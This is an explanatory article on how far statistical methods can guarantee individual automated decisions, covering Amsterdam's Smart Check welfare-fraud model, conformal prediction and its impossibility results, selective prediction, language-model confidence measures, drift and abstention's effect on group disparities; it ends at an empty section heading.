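Amsterdam went further than most organisations in testing for bias. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications that might contain errors. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city explained that a flag did not decide the claim. One official would check whether the application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide. A wrongly flagged applicant could still have to provide bank statements or face a home visit.

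The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to compare the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that measure and three others for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
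| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The same figures imply total error rates, including applications the model should have flagged and didn't, of 40% for Dutch applicants and 42% for non-Dutch ones. A test of equal accuracy with a tolerance of three percentage points would have passed this model, even though it was wrong about roughly two in five applicants. These error rates are estimates that depend on labels from past investigations, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

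To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating, it gave non-Western applicants' cases less weight and Western applicants' cases more. Among those who had needed no investigation, it did the reverse. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and after the change the two rates were nearly equal. But wrong flags as a share of all flags became less equal. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened.

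The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women and Dutch nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged. For women the difference was 22%, according to Lighthouse Reports. With so few applications, chance could account for part of the reversal. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

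Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned it that correcting for migration background would not protect every combination of groups. He argued that the model might still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The chosen metric also could not have protected any one applicant, because it determined only how the wrong flags were divided between groups.

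The city applied the same measure to its caseworkers and found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. No review of individual files had shown this. The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and went back to the caseworkers' process. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare system but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

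## Can any statistical method guarantee a single decision?

No method can use past cases alone to give every decision a useful upper limit on its risk of error. Statisticians have proved this for data in which no record repeats exactly, and most files with dozens of fields come close to that. They have also found weaker guarantees, either for groups named in advance or for most neighbourhoods of similar cases. To set a useful upper limit on the risk for one claimant, the agency needs either many past claimants with exactly her record or an assumption about how much risk can differ between similar records.

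### Which error rate belongs to one person?

Anyone who guarantees a person's risk of a wrong decision has to choose which group's error rate to use. In March, 2% of the agency's decisions and 1.4% of its approvals were wrong. If the scores are calibrated, 9% of approvals at a score of 0.91 were wrong. Among people with the same record as the woman who works irregular shifts, the figure was 10%. She belongs to all four groups, and all four rates are correct. Philosophers call the choice between them the *reference class problem*.

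Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2018) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. A life insurer can estimate this risk from the death rate among past customers of the same age and sex who smoke as much as he does. If it also matches on alcohol and exercise, the rate changes. As it adds more facts, the group shrinks until only Sam is left, and Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle at a stable value along the way. Even for a coin toss, enough physical detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might change the chance of heads to 0% or 100%.

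People often overlook this choice. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the number to a genetics company's website, which apparently gave it as the top of a range for everyone with a mutation in either of two genes.

More data does not always help. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, and 40% of students fail statistics. Either figure could be used as Karl's risk of failing statistics. A better answer would combine them, but Dawid points out that it is far from obvious how to do so.

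Dawid also tries starting from individual forecasts. He considers a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening. Others check the forecasts against the weather on every set of days they could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. If two forecasters with the same information both pass all such checks, their forecasts must converge over time. But either could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the checks cannot determine the probability for any single day. There is also no method that guarantees forecasts that will pass. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, and that a risk is always relative to the information someone used.

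The risk r(x) is relative in the same way, because it depends on what the agency records. Given those records, it is a definite quantity, and an upper limit on it would be useful, but different records could give the same claimant a different risk.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, rejects some people's hope that calibration within groups makes the choice unnecessary. They reason that if a score is calibrated for each race, it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. In Hu's invented counterexample, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. The algorithm is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex.

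| Group that includes Emily | People scoring 8 who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

Emily's chance would be 80% if we trusted the calibration by race, and 67.5% if we looked at women. The narrowest group in the table gives 70%, but her job or a disability could define a narrower one. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, since the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are also a group. Anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

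### Settling a disagreement between two forecasts

Two people can give the same claimant different probabilities, but they can't keep disagreeing across large numbers of claimants. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows how to use the disagreement as a test of their forecasts.

Suppose the agency has two models, A and B, that estimate the chance of eligibility. An analyst lists everyone for whom the estimates differ by more than some margin, and splits the list into those A scores higher and those B scores higher. The first group has 5,000 people, with an average estimate of 90% from A and 70% from B. At least one model must be wrong about the group's eligibility rate. Auditors check 400 people from the group at random and find that 72% are eligible, which refutes A's average of 90%. The analyst lowers A's estimates for the group by 18 points,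 and A's average squared error within the group falls by 0.18², or about 0.03.

She then compares the models again. Each correction reduces one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to stop, and it stops only when the two models agree about nearly everybody. The number of audits needed does not depend on how many features the records have or how complex the models are.

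If two models are equally accurate but differ a lot in their probabilities, an analyst can use them to build a more accurate one, which partly addresses predictive multiplicity. Roth and colleagues explain that multiplicity persists in practice because developers usually pick from one type of model, such as decision trees of limited depth, and the more accurate model may not be of that type.

Two forecasters can agree and still both be wrong, however. Roth and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. No one could tell which is true from a record of dates and rainfall. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day would agree perfectly, but in the second case they would be wrong about each day's chance of rain.

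The models may also keep disagreeing about a few people. If they agree on 99% of the agency's claimants, they still disagree about 1,000 people a month. Roth and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever estimate favours the person. Either is practical when there are few such cases.

### How conformal prediction works

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) begins with the simplest version, *split conformal prediction*. Suppose the agency wants a range for each claimant's monthly income, and wants 90% of the ranges to contain the true value.

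1. The analyst trains a model to predict income on one set of audited claims.
2. She applies it to 19 other audited claims and sorts the sizes of its errors: 4, 9, 15, 21, 28, 34, 41, 50, 58, 67, 75, 88, 102, 120, 145, 170, 205, 240 and 610.
3. She multiplies 90% by 20, which is the number of errors plus one, and gets 18. The 18th smallest error is 240.
4. For each new claimant, she adds 240 to the prediction and subtracts 240 from it. If the model predicts 1,300, the range is 1,060 to 1,540.

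The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. Once the new claimant's true income is known, there will be 20 errors, and hers is equally likely to have any rank. The range contains her true income if her error is among the 18 smallest, and the chance of that is 18 in 20.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes larger errors and so gets wider ranges, but those ranges contain the true value just as often. The argument does require the new claim and the 19 old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Covariate shift or concept shift can break this condition.

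A stricter target can require more audits. For 95%, the analyst would use the 19th smallest error and add and subtract 610. For 99%, she would need the 20th smallest error, but she has only 19, so the range would have to be infinite. A finite range would require at least 99 audited claims. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 claims she might have drawn. With any one set, the long-run share of correct ranges typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points, compared with about one point for a set of 1,000.

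The method also works for yes-or-no answers. Suppose the agency wants 99% of its sets to contain the right answer and has 999 audited claims. For each claim, the analyst records the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. The 990th smallest is 0.88, so for new claims she includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 12%. A claimant with a score of 0.79 gets the set "eligible or not eligible", which must contain the right answer but doesn't help the agency decide. The woman with irregular shifts scored 0.91, so her set is just "eligible".

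Of the people with exactly her record, 10% are not eligible, so the set is wrong for them. That error rate is ten times the 1% target. The guarantee still holds because it is *marginal*, meaning that it averages over all claimants, including many whose sets are almost never wrong.

The doctor in Barber and colleagues' example, who could be wrong about every patient under 25, also offers only marginal coverage. *Conditional coverage* would require each forecast to have a 95% chance of being right, whatever the patient's age, family history and symptoms.

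### Why no method can cover every case

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a method can't have conditional coverage in every possible population unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. The theorem applies when features vary continuously, so no exact record comes up twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

For any claimant and any income, such as 50,000 a month, we can imagine a second population that is identical to the real one except that one claim in a million has exactly this claimant's record and that income. If a method has 95% conditional coverage in every population, its range for this claimant must include 50,000 at least 95% of the time in the second population. But a sample of 1,000 past claims from that population has at least a 99.9% chance of containing none of the added claims, and then it looks like a sample from the real population.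 The method's range must therefore include 50,000 at least 94.9% of the time in the real population too. This figure rises towards 95% as the added claims get rarer.

The same is true of 50 a month, or 5 million. For the claimant's range to include each possible income that often, it must be infinitely wide at least 95% of the time. An analyst could do as well without any data by answering "any income" 95% of the time and giving an empty range otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, each answer must be in the set at least 95% of the time, so both must be in it at least 90% of the time.

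This argument also rules out a general upper limit on r(x). Suppose a method sets a limit for each approved claimant that is correct with 95% probability in any population. Let everyone in the second population with this claimant's exact record be ineligible, so r(x) is 100%. The two populations can't be distinguished from the data, so the method has to set her limit at 100% at least 95% of the time, whichever population the data came from.

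The theorem applies even if risk in the real population varies gently from record to record, with no hidden spikes. The data can't rule out a spike at any record, so a method that must be valid for every population has to allow for one at every record.

A more modest aim would be to guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size, whatever its members have in common. The agency could do this by raising its average coverage. By the arithmetic for groups, it would need 99.5% coverage overall to guarantee 95% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of claims. Barber and colleagues prove that no method valid in every population can do substantially better than this crude approach.

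This is because when no record repeats, someone can use the records to define a group that matches almost any collection of cases, including the ones the method got wrong. If the ranges missed 1% of all claimants, someone could combine those people with enough others to make up a tenth of claims. The ranges would then be wrong for 10% of that group, when the guarantee allows only 5%. To limit the share to 5% or less in every such group, the ranges can miss no more than 0.5% of claimants overall.

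The table shows the price when prediction errors follow a bell curve. Widths are relative to those of an ordinary 95% range.

| Smallest group to protect | Average coverage needed | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 95% | 1.00 |
| 10% of cases | 99.5% | 1.43 |
| 1% of cases | 99.95% | 1.78 |

The last row also requires at least 1,999 audited claims. If very large errors are more common than under a bell curve, as they often are for incomes, the ranges must be even wider.

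Even if a forecaster were right about each person, no later test could confirm it for numerical outcomes, as Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. They call a forecaster *individually calibrated* if, for people with any given record, the outcome falls below the forecast's median half the time, below its 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on. An ordinary forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same record, can achieve this only if its forecast matches the true distribution of outcomes for every record.

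Suppose a test on a finite set of data passes such a forecaster 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues show that the test also passes it at least 95% of the time in some other population where the forecaster is badly calibrated for practically everybody. The example of rainy days chosen before the start of time suggests why. If each record has one fixed outcome and nobody sees the same record twice, the outcomes can look exactly like chance.

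Zhao and colleagues get around this problem by randomising the forecasts. The forecaster might put a person's median a little too high on one occasion and a little too low on another, so that no person or group always gets an error in the same direction. They derive a sufficient condition for individual calibration that can be verified with a finite data set. But they acknowledge that the result means less than it would for a non-randomised forecaster, since part of the probability comes from the forecaster's own random draws. Averaging many forecasts for the same person destroys individual calibration. For most tasks, a randomised forecaster can also be individually calibrated but useless, so training has to reward precise forecasts as well.

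### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The impossibility results don't rule out guarantees for a limited list of groups, provided that someone draws up the list before looking at the audited claims used to set the ranges. The simplest method is to run conformal prediction separately in each group. If the agency does this for students, pensioners and everyone else, each group gets its own error threshold and its own 99% guarantee, still assuming only exchangeability. Each group then needs at least 99 audited claims of its own, because with fewer, every range for that group includes every possible answer.

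Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the groups can also depend on the true answer. The agency could require that at least 99% of eligible claimants get a set that includes "eligible". If it then refused only people whose set contained just "not eligible", it would wrongly refuse at most 1% of eligible claimants on average. To do this, it would need enough audited claims from eligible people, including some whom it had refused.

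Separate runs do not work for groups that overlap, such as students and women. Barber and colleagues instead give each person the widest range that any of their groups requires. This is valid for any list of groups, but the ranges are reasonably narrow only if the groups are simple enough, as measured by their *VC dimension*, the largest number of records that the groups can separate in every possible way. If a group can be "everyone within some distance of some record", and there are 20 numerical features, the dimension is 21. Barber and colleagues prove that the ranges are close to the best of their kind if the dimension is far below δn/(log n)², where n is the number of audited claims used to set the ranges and δ is the size of the smallest group to protect, as a share of the population. With 100,000 audited claims and groups of at least 10%, δn/(log n)² is only about 75.

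Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, object that this method can be impossible to compute and can give ranges much wider than necessary. In their own method, the threshold depends on which groups a person belongs to, and they fit it for all the groups together. One version uses some randomness and achieves the target coverage exactly in every group on the list. The version without randomness achieves at least the target, and exceeds it by no more than

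number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of cases)

Suppose the agency lists 20 groups, audits 9,999 claims and aims for 90% coverage. In a group with a tenth of all claims, coverage will be between 90% and 92%. In a group with 1% of claims, the formula's upper limit is 110%. Coverage can't exceed 100% anyway, so this limit has no effect, and the ranges there could be far too wide.

Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee also covers some kinds of drift. It still holds if the listed groups become more or less common, as long as the mix of people within each group stays the same and there is no concept shift. When a collection of shifts is too rich for an exact guarantee, the method instead estimates the coverage under each shift.

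*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, does something similar for probabilities. It requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a long list of groups that can overlap. An algorithm finds a group where the average score doesn't match the average outcome, corrects the scores there and repeats, much as when reconciling two models. The data it needs grows only modestly with the number of groups. Roth and colleagues cite medical applications in which it improved predictions for individuals.

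In Hu's example, adding women to the list of groups would correct a miscalibrated score like Emily's for women on average. The list might still omit white 20-year-old women, and if they were added, it might omit those who share Emily's job. Hu grants that a longer list brings the scores closer to solving the reference class problem, but an imperfect model will always be miscalibrated for some group. According to Roth and colleagues, two models can be multicalibrated on the same list and still give many individuals very different probabilities.

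### Guarantees for most neighbourhoods

A claimant may care less about official categories than about people whose records are similar to hers. Lee and Ren offer a guarantee for neighbourhoods of similar records, though not for every neighbourhood. It limits the average of the squared error rate, which gives more weight to neighbourhoods with very high error rates than the ordinary average does.

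A single record rarely provides the matched pairs needed to estimate this average, but two different claimants can belong to the same neighbourhood. The method draws neighbourhoods at random and assigns two audited claims to each. Among the pairs where both claims fall inside their neighbourhood, it calculates the share for which the ranges miss both claims. It then widens the ranges until that share, plus a small safety margin, is at most the square of the target.

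With a target of 10%, at most a quarter of neighbourhoods can then have an error rate of 20% or more. An ordinary average of 10% would allow up to half. Using groups of three claims instead of pairs lowers the limit from a quarter to an eighth. Lee and Ren tested the method in simulations and on measurements of abalone, a shellfish. Where ordinary conformal prediction already covered different kinds of cases evenly, the new method's ranges were about as wide.

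The method assumes only that the claims are independent draws from one population, but it can need a lot of data. If each neighbourhood holds a tenth of all claims and the target is 10%, the formula for the method's threshold gives infinite ranges until the agency has about 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 audited claims. If each neighbourhood holds 1%, the agency needs about a million pairs. Even then, a claimant cannot learn from the guarantee whether her own neighbourhood is one of the bad ones, and the error rate within a neighbourhood is itself an average.

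### What smoothness assumptions buy

Assuming *smoothness* makes it possible to bound the risk of error in a single decision. The assumption limits how much r(x) can differ between similar records, which rules out the hidden spikes in the impossibility proof. Suppose risk differs by at most two percentage points between the woman with irregular shifts and anyone whose record is within a certain distance of hers. If 3% of decisions about those people are wrong, her risk is at most 5%, plus an allowance for sampling error in the 3%.

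It depends on the two-point assumption, which the agency can't confirm from its data. A spike at her record would not show up in the audits unless someone with that record had been audited. Barber and colleagues also note that, in the usual results based on smoothness, coverage for each record approaches the target as the sample grows but isn't guaranteed at any particular sample size.

Zhao and colleagues add that smoothness becomes less useful as the number of features increases. Suppose the agency has 20 features, each spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and it wants a cube-shaped neighbourhood containing 1% of claimants. The cube has to span 79% of the range of every feature, compared with 1% if there were only one feature. Two people in it could differ greatly in income, rent, savings and household size, so a limit of two points between them would be hard to defend.

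Benefit rules also create jumps in eligibility. A claimant just under the income limit is eligible and one just over it is not, but the model may give them nearly the same score. The agency knows where this jump is, so it can limit comparisons to claimants on the same side. It may not know about every jump that a combination of rules creates.

The agency could avoid assuming smoothness by using fewer features. With three features of four categories each, only 64 different records are possible, and the agency could audit decisions for each one many times. If it checked 300 random decisions for one of these records and found no errors, it could say with 95% confidence that r(x) for that record was at most 1%. To be 95% confident that the 1% limit held for all 64 records at once, it would need about 710 error-free checks for each, or roughly 45,600 in total.

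These limits would apply to every decision, but only relative to three facts. People who match on all three could still face very different risks for reasons the agency had chosen to ignore. Dawid thinks this trade-off can be worthwhile in court, where judges may prefer a well-tested risk estimate based on a few characteristics to an untested one based on many. He suggests that a statute could specify which characteristics count, though a person could still appeal on the ground that the list omits something relevant to the case.

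## Can a system pick out the decisions it is likely to get wrong?

Even without a limit on r(x) for each claimant, the agency can try to find its riskiest decisions and give them to staff. This often lowers the error rate among the decisions that stay automatic. But any guarantee about those decisions again covers only their average error, and some decisions made with high confidence can still carry a high risk of error.

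### Calibration and discrimination

A *confidence score* estimates the probability that a decision is right. At the agency, it is the model's score for an approval and one minus the score for a refusal. To be useful, it needs calibration and *discrimination*, the tendency for right decisions to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

If a system gave every decision a confidence of 98% and had an error rate of 2%, it would be perfectly calibrated. But its confidence wouldn't discriminate between right and wrong decisions, so it couldn't help anyone choose which 5,000 claims to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures calibration and discrimination separately, using AUROC for discrimination. AUROC here compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, so the system that always gives 98% scores 0.5, the same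 as chance.

Discrimination is also possible without calibration. If the agency halved every confidence score, the scores would be wrong, but their order, which determines which claims go to staff, would stay the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that a correction that preserves the order can't improve the choice of cases. They tested temperature scaling, a common correction that can change the order slightly, on image classifiers. It greatly improved the calibration of the confidence scores but hardly improved how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most.

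A better-calibrated score can be less useful for picking out likely errors. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small language models on 842 questions and compared their stated confidence with how often ten answers to the same question agreed. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement was twice as good at separating questions by accuracy. Stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, which was only 28%.

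### Passing doubtful cases to staff

In *selective prediction*, a system decides only the cases in which its confidence reaches a threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of cases it decides and *selective risk* as the error rate among them. Suppose the agency's scores are calibrated and its March claims divide up as follows:

| Minimum confidence | Sent to staff | Decided automatically | Errors among these | Selective risk |
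|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 95,000 | 950 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 90,000 | 600 | 0.67% |
| 0.99 | 30% | 70,000 | 200 | 0.29% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. If confidence did not distinguish wrong decisions from right ones, the curve would be flat at 2%. If every wrong decision had lower confidence than every right one, the agency could remove all its errors by sending 2% of claims to staff. No score based on the recorded features can separate them this well, because people with the same record get the same score even when only some of them are eligible.

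The benefit also depends on how accurate the staff are. With a threshold of 0.90, they receive 5,000 claims, of which the model would have got 21% wrong. If staff get 10% of these wrong, the agency makes 950 automatic errors and 500 human ones, or 1,450 in total.

The agency can't see the error counts in this table, so it has to choose its threshold from a sample of audited decisions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presented a method for doing this with a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a similar procedure, which would work like this for a target of 1%:

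1. Auditors check 10,000 random decisions.
2. The analyst starts with a high threshold. At 0.99, she finds 20 errors among 7,000 accepted decisions, so she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.42%.
3. She lowers the threshold until this upper limit exceeds 1%. At 0.95, she finds 60 errors among 9,000 decisions, and the limit is 0.83%. At 0.90, she finds 95 among 9,500, and the limit is 1.2%.
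4. She keeps 0.95, the last threshold that passed, and sends 10% of claims to staff.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states that such a procedure keeps the selective risk at or below the target with high probability over the choice of audited cases, whether or not the scores are calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a bound for the simpler rule of choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target on the audited data.

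Both results limit the average error over the accepted cases, so some people can still face a much higher risk, just as they can under a limit on the overall error rate. A claimant approved at a confidence of 0.95 has a 5% risk of error, five times the target.

The case of the woman with irregular shifts, who scored 0.91, would now go to an official. That could help her more than a better threshold would, because the official can ask about a second job.

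### Conformal sets with one answer

The agency could also use conformal prediction to choose which cases to automate. It would act whenever the prediction set contains a single answer and pass the rest on. But even if the sets miss the truth 10% of the time overall, single answers can be wrong more often than that.

For a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong. All the other misses must therefore be single answers. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the resulting error rate:

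error rate among single answers = (overall miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-answer sets

If 10% of sets miss the correct answer, half of all sets contain one answer and none are empty, then 10/50, or 20%, of the single answers are wrong. If 4% of sets are empty, the error rate among single answers is (10 − 4)/50, or 12%. This rate is close to the miss rate when nearly all sets contain one answer. With a miss rate of 1%, no empty sets and 96% single answers, 1.04% of the single answers are wrong.

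An operator can estimate this rate without waiting for outcomes by counting the empty and single-answer sets in a batch. The estimate still requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that the exact formula applies when the calibration data are updated after every case. With a fixed calibration set, the operator has to allow for random variation in which cases the set contains.

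The method can leave a lot of work for staff. In one experiment with a simple predictor, at most about 40% of sets contained a single answer, so at least about 60% of cases would have gone to a person. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a way to produce single-answer sets more often while keeping the same overall coverage. As with a threshold, the error rate is an average over everyone who gets a single answer.

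### How well language models' confidence predicts their errors

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 language models on 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gives four levels of confidence. These are some of the results:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the most confident half |
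|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.717 | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.646 | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.617 | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.522 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.031 | 85.3% | 71.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the most accurate models, but it kept 97% of its answers, and the ones it withdrew were right as often as those it kept. DeepSeek-R1's confidence was almost perfectly inverted. It withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of the withdrawn answers were right. Reversing its confidence ranking would give an AUROC of 0.97, but an operator would need labelled answers to discover the inversion. Even Sonnet's confidence varied by type of question, with an AUROC of 0.965 on tests of executive function and 0.485 on tests of prospective regulation. Two yes-or-no choices measure confidence only coarsely, so a finer scale might separate right answers from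 wrong ones better.

A model's apparent confidence can also depend on the form of the question. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, models gave confidence ratings of 90 or more out of 100 in 87% of cases. They could then answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a two-point deduction for a wrong one. Answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions they had rated at 90 or more. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

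Measuring confidence at a different point, or in a different way, can make it better at identifying likely errors. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, before it solved them and 0.791 afterwards. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with a computed and calibrated measure in four models. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, against 0.03 to 0.11 for the computed measure, and was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

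But computed confidence can fail on unusual cases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examined diagnoses of rare diseases. For the largest model tested, confidence based on the probability of the answer's words had an AUROC of 0.79 on the less rare diseases and 0.36 on the rarest. A hospital that used this score to decide which diagnoses to keep among the rarest cases would tend to keep the wrong ones and set aside the right ones.

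Some newer systems, called *decision models*, return a choice from a fixed list with a probability for each option, instead of text. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 of them on 1,273 exam questions. If an operator had accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the results would have varied widely:

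| Decision model | Answers accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Luna Decisions | 979 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 | 110 | 10.8% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 | 96 | 12.8% |

The 0.90 threshold cut JEV's error rate from 11.7% to 1.7% while keeping 69% of its answers. Kev 4B had the lowest overall accuracy of the 13 models, at 68%, but few of its confident answers were wrong. Solar Decide gave its accepted answers an average probability of 97.9%, but only 89.2% of them were right. An organisation that switched models and kept the same threshold could therefore make several times as many errors. The questions were public, so some models may have seen them in training, and each question offered four possible answers, unlike decisions about real patients.

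JEV was well calibrated on these confident answers, but it may not be on other questions. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows how to detect some miscalibration without knowing any right answers. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of customers' messages ask for a refund and, when asked separately, that 50% do not. The true shares must add up to 100%, so the two estimates are off by at least 10 percentage points on average. Kato applied a more elaborate version of this check to four predictors, including JEV, on two datasets. All seven final tests found miscalibration, with lower bounds on the average error ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. A lower bound of zero would not have shown that a model was calibrated, because its answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

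All these tests concern separate answers, not an AI agent's confidence over a whole task.

### When the data or the software change

Drift can undermine both the ranking of cases and the guarantee. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures and on tissue slides from a different hospital. As the shift grew, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would give. The classifiers became confident in wrong answers, so abstaining when confidence was low no longer left them with the easy cases.

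Concept shift can be worse. April's new income limit causes 10,000 wrongful refusals. If the model makes all of them with a confidence of at least 0.95, none goes to staff. Automatic errors then rise from 600 to 10,600, and selective risk rises from 0.67% to 11.8%, while the share of claims sent to staff stays at 10%.

A threshold can also give different results for identical cases. *DFIP* (Pelaseyed and Zabihi, October 2026), an audit of ways to speed up decision models, compared the original and faster versions of a model called Clef-Flash on 2,473 matched requests. Every choice stayed the same and no probability moved by more than 0.0056, but confidence crossed 0.9 in 21 cases. A rule that sent cases below 0.9 to staff would have treated those requests differently depending on the version. A second test found 14 more crossings. The audit did not measure whether the changes would have made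 decisions more or less accurate.

Simply repeating a question can have the same effect. Freyer and colleagues asked JEV each question three times. It gave the same answer every time for 98% of questions, but exactly the same probability for only 45%. The probability changed by about 0.014 on average between two runs, so the change would matter mainly for answers close to the threshold.

### Whether abstention widens gaps between groups

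Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on five datasets of images and text. In one, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy in the next-worst rose from 77% to 95%. In another, a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

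Declining to decide uncertain cases can raise a group's error rate because the model is confident in some of its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already have a chest tube, so the model may learn to look for the tube. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. Suppose a group has 1,000 cases, and the model is confidently wrong about 100 of them and right about the rest. If it declines to decide 300 of the cases it would have got right, the group's error rate among automatic decisions rises from 10% to about 14%.

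Later studies also found gaps between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a model's uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertain cases improved overall performance in predicting incomes, but false negative rates still differed by as much as 40 percentage points between white men and black women.

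How well a model's confidence identifies its likely errors may also depend on the language. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model answered only the 20% of medical questions it was most confident about. Its error rate fell from 44% to 10% in English and from 57% to 35% in Arabic, so the gap between the languages roughly doubled. The questions differed between the two languages, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

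Abstention can be spread evenly across some groups and unevenly across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly, and set them to abstain on 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. Groups with equal abstention rates can still have different error rates, so an operator has to check both.

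Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy in all groups. The method requires group labels during training, which an organisation may not have.

### Compensating people for wrong forecasts

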